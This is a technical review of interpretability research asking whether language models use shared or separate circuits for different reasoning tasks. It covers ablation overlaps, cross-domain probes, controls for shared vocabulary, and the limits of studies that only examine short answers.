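In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured overlap and ran ablations in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two people receives an object, finding an object's color in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of the model's parts. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

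They did this first with attention heads and MLP blocks and then with neurons, using two refinements of attribution patching. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

| Unit and method | Share of one prompt's parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | Damage beyond that from random parts, as a share of original accuracy | Extra damage compared with other tasks' circuits |
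|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, each task used mostly the same components from one prompt to the next, but other tasks used many of those components too. Circuits found with integrated gradients overlapped by 0.56 on average between tasks, and removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but they covered only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered for any one prompt. Replacing the removed components' outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

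Part of this contrast comes from how much of the model the ablation removes. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 MLP blocks. A model without them is unlikely to do anything well, and there are no other MLP blocks to use for a matched random set. In the two Gemma models, which have 26 MLP blocks, the circuits consisted almost entirely of these blocks. Two random sets of 24 of the 26 blocks would overlap by 0.86 on average, so the overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in these models are little evidence about whether the tasks share components.

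The neuron circuits were much smaller, about 1% of all neurons in one of the Gemma models. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the extra damage from removing a task's own circuit fell to 15 to 18 points. That is still far more than for heads and MLP blocks, so circuit size doesn't explain the whole difference.

The components identified also depend on the prompts. For the color task and both sets of science questions, the altered prompt reordered the answer options so that the correct letter changed. This picks out components that track letters, and would miss one that retrieves the same scientific fact in both versions. Under relevance patching, the heads and MLP blocks for these three tasks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, which may reflect their shared format more than any shared reasoning.

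The study is least informative about deduction. On the true-or-false expressions, guessing would score 50% and four of the five models scored between 57% and 72%, so there was little room for an ablation to lower their scores. The study also included no tasks that required a long series of steps.

Li and Subramani also examined the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B, which were 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about the problem. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the task about people. A head that finds the relevant words in any problem could well contribute to a general skill, but showing that the shared components belong to a reasoning skill would require a control task that doesn't need reasoning.

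### Why a claim must name its unit and method

The two attribution methods often found different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, and their circuits of neurons by 0.16. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, since circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 under integrated gradients. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.23 means they share about 37% of their parts, and an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72%.

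The claim that rotas and seating plans use the same circuit can be true of MLP blocks and false of neurons, or true under one method and false under another. Someone else could check a more specific claim, such as that among the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks under integrated gradients, the two circuits overlap by 0.6, compared with 0.3 for random sets with the same mix of heads and blocks, and that removing the rota circuit lowers the score on seating plans by 40 points more than removing random components does. The researcher should also describe the pairs of prompts. If the result holds for a second method and a smaller unit, it is much less likely to depend on how the researcher looked for it.

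Using smaller units doesn't necessarily resolve the question. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in one Gemma model using features, patterns of activity that a separate program learns to pick out. Circuits made of features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

### Training a probe in one domain and testing it in another

A model could also represent something in the same way in two domains, whichever parts do the processing. A simple classifier called a probe can test for this. The researcher gives the model sets of clues, each with a proposed rota, and records the list of numbers at one layer after the last word. She then trains the probe to tell from these numbers whether a rota breaks any clues. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is high enough. If the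 same weights also identify faulty seating plans, the model probably represents a broken constraint similarly in both domains.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) tested this kind of inference with grammar. For each of 17 languages, he trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are" and "the keys is". He then tested each probe on the other 16 languages, which gave 272 results. Probes transferred less well between languages with less similar grammar (a correlation of −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages shared more of their representation.

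However, some of the probes didn't work even in their own language. Accuracy was 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic, where guessing would give 50%. These were four of the five languages that differed most from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47 and explained about half as much of the variation. Leaving them out also narrowed the range of distances, which by itself would weaken the correlation, so Rahbar concluded that he couldn't tell from his data how much of the pattern came from faulty probes. Researchers should report a probe's accuracy on new problems from its own domain, because poor transfer from a probe that never worked isn't evidence about the other domain.

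A second check is to break the match being studied and see how far the score falls. In another experiment, Rahbar trained language models to arrange 627 sentences internally in a way that resembled people's brain responses to them. For the smallest model, this raised a similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34. When he shuffled the brain data so that each sentence was paired with the response to a different one, the score still reached 0.31. Nearly all of the rise was therefore unrelated to how the brain responded to particular sentences.

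For a probe, the equivalent is to shuffle the training labels. A probe trained on rotas with shuffled labels should, averaged over many shuffles, do no better than guessing at finding faulty seating plans. The real probe's accuracy has to exceed the range of accuracies from the shuffled runs.

In a further test, Rahbar added the pattern found by one language's probe to the model's activity while it read another language. This strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences more than adding random patterns of the same size did, which is evidence that the model uses the pattern and doesn't merely contain it. The benefit seemed to shrink as the languages became less similar. Treating the 272 pairs of languages as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006 for this trend. But the pairs are not independent, just as the cells of a transfer matrix are not, and shuffling the 17 languages gave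 a p-value of 0.155, which is not significant.

### Checking for shared vocabulary

A probe can also transfer because the same words tend to accompany errors in both domains. If faulty rotas and faulty seating plans both tend to contain "next to", a probe that detects the phrase will work on both, even though it doesn't detect broken constraints.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a moral question was about rules or consequences. Rule questions began "Given the social rule that", and consequence questions began "Considering the outcomes and effects". The examples came from four sources, and Shi tested the probe on each one after training it on the other three. Its accuracy was 100%, 90% and 100% on three sources but only 51.7% on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with the same words. This suggests that the probe relied on wording.

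Shi then wrote 32 questions in new words and compared the probe with classifiers that saw only the text.

| Classifier | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's activity | 100% | 59.4% |
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-picked keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |

Word counts matched the probe's perfect score on the original wording, so that score is no evidence that the probe detected anything beyond word use. With the new wording, the probe got 19 of 32 questions right, which is about one standard error above the 16 expected from guessing and well below the keyword list's score. The probe beat the better of the two word-count classifiers by 9.4 points, or three questions. The paper reports this lead as 15.6 points, which is the probe's lead over the worse classifier.

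Pradhan and Goley (2026) provide stronger evidence of transfer in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They trained probes to distinguish suitable statistical methods from impressive-sounding but unsuitable ones in reports about customer retention, advertising and disease. They measured transfer by the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example of one kind than to a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. This probability averaged 0.83 across domains for one model and 0.92 for another. For a probe for impossible statistics, it was only 0.52 and 0.56.

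Pradhan and Goley also tested simpler explanations. Descriptions of unsuitable methods from any two domains shared at most 17% of their words. The density of technical terms could separate the two kinds of report within a domain, but which kind had the higher density varied by domain, so a classifier based on it averaged 0.33 when applied to a new domain. After they removed the part of the model's activity that tracked this density, the probes still scored 0.93 and 0.89. The main weakness is that the study covered only three domains, each with one basic text for each kind of method, so the result rests on very few independent examples.

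Another option is to remove test examples that contain telltale words, but this can remove every example of the behavior being tested. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tried this with attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Every attempt contained at least one of the 50 most distinctive words, so none were left.

If a skill fails to transfer between domains that share no words, this doesn't prove that only vocabulary transferred when they did share words. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), models learned a grammatical rule in one language and then trained on another. The rule carried over reliably when the languages shared all their vocabulary and hardly at all when they shared none. But when both languages were versions of English with only a small shared vocabulary, transfer was weak at first and recovered with more training. A few shared words may be enough for a model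 to connect two domains, so it is worth testing with a small shared vocabulary as well as none.

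## What internal studies have found about reasoning tasks

Studies of language models' internals have found evidence for both separate and shared reasoning skills. The largest study found that formal, physical and social reasoning tasks depend mostly on different neurons. Others found attention heads that do the same job in otherwise very different tasks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different parts of the models on different kinds of task.

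### Separate neurons for four kinds of task

Han and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short programs), nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. Each group corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain.

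One study used attribution patching to rank the neurons in the MLP blocks for each task and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks' top neurons averaged 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. While the model worked on one task, the study then set the top neurons from another task to the values they would have had if the problem had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

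Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies two-thirds of the same-domain pairs and dominates these averages. The results for each domain vary widely.

| Domain whose neurons were changed | Loss on its other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
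| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The same-domain loss is 19.1 points when each domain is weighted equally. The difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant, so the evidence for separate social neurons comes mainly from the overlaps.

The losses are also large partly because the substituted values push the model toward a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models tested, setting the neurons to zero or to their average value caused losses of only 1.5 to 8.5 points in the same domain and under 1 point in other domains. The top neurons clearly influence the answer, but the model usually doesn't need them to reach it.

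### What "separate" means at 3%

The overlaps are Jaccard values that are not corrected for chance. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so 3.0% is about 60 times the chance level. In the smallest of the six models, two random sets of 1,311 neurons would typically share one or two neurons, while an overlap of 3.0% means sharing about 76. The important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which raises the chance level, but it would only double even if they all lay in half of the layers.

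Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than unrelated sets would, so "separate" can only mean that they share fewer than tasks in the same domain do. Even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of their top neurons.

The contrast also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with equal weight for each domain.

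| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Loss within a domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Among the most influential 5% of neurons, tasks in different domains overlap almost three-quarters as much as tasks in the same domain, and changing another domain's neurons lowers performance by nearly 17 points. The separation between domains is strongest among the few most influential neurons. A general reasoning process with a moderate influence on every task could easily be missing from the top 0.1%.

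### Could wording explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt template with two solved examples. To check whether these similarities in the prompts could explain the overlaps, Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways, ranging from word counts to sentence embeddings, and sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure. They compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. Sorting by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while sentence embeddings, the highest-scoring prompt measure, scored 0.39.

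Among pairs of tasks with equally similar prompts, those from the same domain still had more neurons in common. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations under three of the measures of prompt similarity, but only 0.14 under sentence embeddings. Shared vocabulary therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though shared meaning may explain a good part of it.

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. A problem counted as solved only if the model got both the original and the altered version right, so guessing would solve 25%. GPT-2 solved 77% of the language problems but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, and this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. In the large models, the ratio was between 3.5 and 5.9. Han and colleagues conclude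 that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

This shows that the prompts don't produce the pattern in every model. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so attribution patching had little to trace. GPT-2 also represents the meaning of a text less well than a large model does, so a large model might still group tasks by subject for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A stricter control would keep the subject and change the task, for example by asking a large model a grammar question and a physics question about the same sinking chain.

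### The same sums in digits and in words

A model with a general skill of addition should add forty-four and twenty-two as well as it adds 44 and 22. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 base models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in three languages. They then identified each model's digit circuit, the top 1% of its MLP neurons for problems in digits, and measured how much it overlapped with the circuit for each language.

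| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models did better on the formats with more overlap. Three languages are too few to rule out chance, so the correlations across models are better evidence. Models whose English circuit was more like their digit circuit tended to do better in English.

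The digit circuit also helped predict which problems a model would solve. The researchers swapped the plus or minus sign in each problem, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22, and recorded the model's answers to both versions. They then estimated how much the digit circuit contributed to the model's preference for its first answer over its second. Because this method uses the model's own answers, it works even when most of them are wrong. Correct answers relied more on the digit circuit in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, so the circuit's contribution is a useful but far from decisive predictor.

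To check that these estimates reflected real effects, de Varda and colleagues replaced the activity of the digit circuit's neurons and measured how much the model's preference changed. The effect was larger on problems the model had solved, and it predicted success much better than the effect of replacing random neurons from the same layers did.

On problems stated in words, low use of a model's digit circuit predicts failure better than high use predicts success. A model that hardly uses the circuit nearly always fails, but one that does use it may still fail for another reason, such as misreading a number. Suppose a model hardly uses the circuit on 500 problems and solves 10 of them, and uses it heavily on another 500 and solves 300. Predicting failure on the first group would be right 98% of the time, while predicting success on the second would be right only 60% of the time.

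Low accuracy can also produce this kind of asymmetry. If a model solves only 6.8% of the Italian problems, predicting failure every time is 93% accurate and requires no information from inside the model. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers therefore selected problems so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct. Each format's circuit still predicted success in the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. The circuits are thus informative even when accuracy is high, but these correlations don't show whether the asymmetry remains.

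The model's uncertainty just before it answers is a simpler predictor of success. De Varda and colleagues measured this by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in success in English, compared with 11.0% for use of the digit circuit. In Spanish the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%, and in Italian 11.1% and 6.0%. Entropy is the better starting point for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, though the circuit adds some information in all three languages.

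Low use of the addition circuit may also help explain why a model gets a problem wrong, but the explanation is incomplete. A model that can't read Italian number words has nothing to pass to the circuit, so low use could result from not understanding the problem. To show that using the circuit makes the model succeed, an experimenter would have to increase its use on problems the model gets wrong and see whether accuracy rises.

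### Attention heads that several tasks use

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of colored objects and has to give the color of one of them. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 4%.

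In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and others use this information to choose and copy an earlier word. In the name task, another group, called "inhibition heads", makes the copying heads less likely to copy the repeated name. These heads are also active in the color task, but they spread their attention over all the colors and don't help the model choose the right one. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colors right.

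The researchers then made four heads attend to the two wrong colors in each problem, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the intervention supplied the information about which colors were wrong. One of the four heads makes the model less likely to output whatever that head attends to, and adjusting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Adjusting the inhibition heads gave better evidence, because it changed the copying heads as expected from the names task. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

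Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a more widely used mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a set length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in the same layer refer back to the requested length as the model writes. One head's output is largest early in the sentence, another's grows in the middle, and the third's is largest just before the end. Together, they track how much is left to write.

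The prompt doesn't have to state the requested length. When a prompt contained two random strings of 40 characters, for example, the model predicted that a third would have about the same length. When the researchers replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end sooner. The heads' representation of length also resembles one that other researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it to place line breaks.

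To look for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues trained probes on the output of the heads' layer and searched 10,000 samples of ordinary text and 5,000 conversations. The probes responded throughout a haiku and near the end of DNA sequences, lists of coin tosses, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. This evidence is weaker than that from the replacement experiments, because the researchers hand-picked the interesting examples. They also identified the three heads by the size of their output, and did not switch them off to see which tasks the model then did worse on.

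Copying a word and counting down are useful steps in many tasks, but neither is reasoning. They are more like Thorndike's identical elements, small things that otherwise different tasks share. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Dunefsky and colleagues, found that Llama uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which comes closer to reasoning.

Tasks may also share heads because they require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. Both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, and the paper acknowledges that the heads may handle that answer rather than the weighing of evidence.

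### Tracing components through a whole solution

Most of these methods measure what affects the next few tokens. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, instead looked for components that affect whether a whole written solution turns out to be correct. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets credit according to how much better it is than the others, as in GRPO. The importance of a component is then

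importance = Σ activity × average gradient × credit

where the sum runs over every token in the solution. The gradient is that of the token's log probability, averaged over several points between zero and the actual activity, as in integrated gradients. A component scores highly if it makes the steps of good solutions more likely and those of bad solutions less likely.

Li and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Switching off the top components cut its MATH-500 score from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random ones cut it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of following everyday instructions, the top components mattered no more than random ones. The top components therefore seem to matter for mathematics but not for everything the model writes.

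The evidence that the components found on MATH-500 support reasoning in other domains is weaker. Strengthening them raised the model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 11.6% to 21.3% (from 19 to 35 of its 164 problems). Three other ways of choosing what to strengthen gave scores between 12.8% and 15.2%. But the starting score is very low, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting.

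For commonsense reasoning, the researchers used components found on programming problems, so the result is not evidence about the components found on mathematical problems. The score rose from 21.1% to 22.7% on a five-option test, where random guessing would average 20%.

### One task, several mechanisms

Comparing the circuits of two tasks makes sense only if each task has one circuit. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on another variant of the same task. The table groups their 136 pairs of variants by task.

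| Task | Both circuits worked on the other variant | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the box task, a circuit can become much less faithful when only the object's position changes and the logic stays the same. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a circuit for one variant works on another but not the reverse, the first variant may need everything the second does and more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on three.

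Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the problems before looking for circuits. Their method, data-driven circuit discovery, calculates which connections matter for each problem, groups problems with similar results and finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. In all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more meaningful than random ones, so it can detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

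A model may contain several circuits for the same problems. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could supply the right name in sentences like the one about Matthew and Robert, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Each circuit scored 100% with the rest of the model switched off, but the two overlapped by only 4.1%, about twice the chance level. Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is therefore not enough to show that the tasks require different computations.

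It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. When the researchers switched off only the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names, even though it contained over 90% of the second circuit. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when other parts of the model are switched off. The search may have found a way to do the task that the model doesn't normally use.

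### Why the findings differ

Studies of attention heads find components shared between tasks more often than studies of MLP neurons do. Han and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons, so they could not have detected the heads that copy words or count down. *RACE* (2026) compared attention and MLP neurons in the same models by selecting the top 1% of neurons for mathematics, programming and general text. Of the attention neurons selected for at least one of the three, 26.4% were selected for all three, compared with 8.5% of the MLP neurons. Two tasks could therefore use the same heads to move information and different MLP neurons to process it, as Li and Subramani's contrast between large components and neurons also suggests.

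The choice of tasks affects how much sharing a study finds. Merullo and colleagues picked two tasks they suspected shared a step, and Dunefsky and colleagues started from one mechanism and searched for more examples of it. Han and colleagues chose tasks to represent four broad domains. Searching for a common step will turn up more sharing than averaging over many tasks, so a finding of high sharing and a finding of low sharing can both be true of the same model.

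At the 1% cutoff, Han and colleagues' tasks overlapped by 9.8% within domains and 4.7% across them. The low overlap across domains is weak evidence that the domains have no reasoning process in common, because even the same sum in two formats can overlap little. In de Varda and colleagues' models, the same sums overlapped by only 6.9% between digits and Italian, and by 14.5% between digits and English. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and many of the Italian answers were wrong.

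### Do results from short answers hold for long reasoning?

Han et al. and de Varda et al. both measured neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. Today's strongest models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Later steps can use the text of earlier ones, so the reasoning happens at many points and perhaps in different parts of the model.

Short-answer studies could underestimate how many components different subjects share, because they leave out activities such as planning and checking, which might use the same components in every subject. But measuring only the final answer to a long solution could overestimate the sharing. If a model has just written that Cara works on Monday, it can answer "Who works on Monday?" by copying her name, and the circuit for that token may consist of copying heads that any task would use.

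*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) traced the attention heads that support written solutions to mathematical word problems in one fairly small model. It measured their effect at the first token of the final answer, and it warns that these heads may also handle formatting and answer placement. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial problems with explicit logical structure, and it cautions that its circuits may not carry over to free-form reasoning.

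Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that methods made for short answers can miss the components that matter in long ones. They switched off random groups of components while a model wrote its solutions and noted which groups lowered its accuracy most. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which wrote about 4,000 tokens per solution, integrated gradients applied to the probability of the answer found only 6.6% of the components in the groups that mattered most, about the same as a random selection (6.4%). The method that credits components for the whole solution found 24.6%. Testing components in random groups is imprecise, so even a perfect method might not have scored close to 100%.

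Han and colleagues give one example of a longer answer, in which Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat affects a rubber band. Switching off the language neurons left the physics correct but introduced grammatical mistakes, and switching off the physical reasoning neurons did the reverse. They would expect this if the separation extends to written explanations, but a single example can't establish that it does.

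An experimenter could let the model write full solutions to rota and seating-plan problems, switching off the rota circuit only while the model rules out arrangements. If the model then made more mistakes at that step in seating plans, but could still copy names and lay out its answers, the two tasks would probably share part of the reasoning itself.
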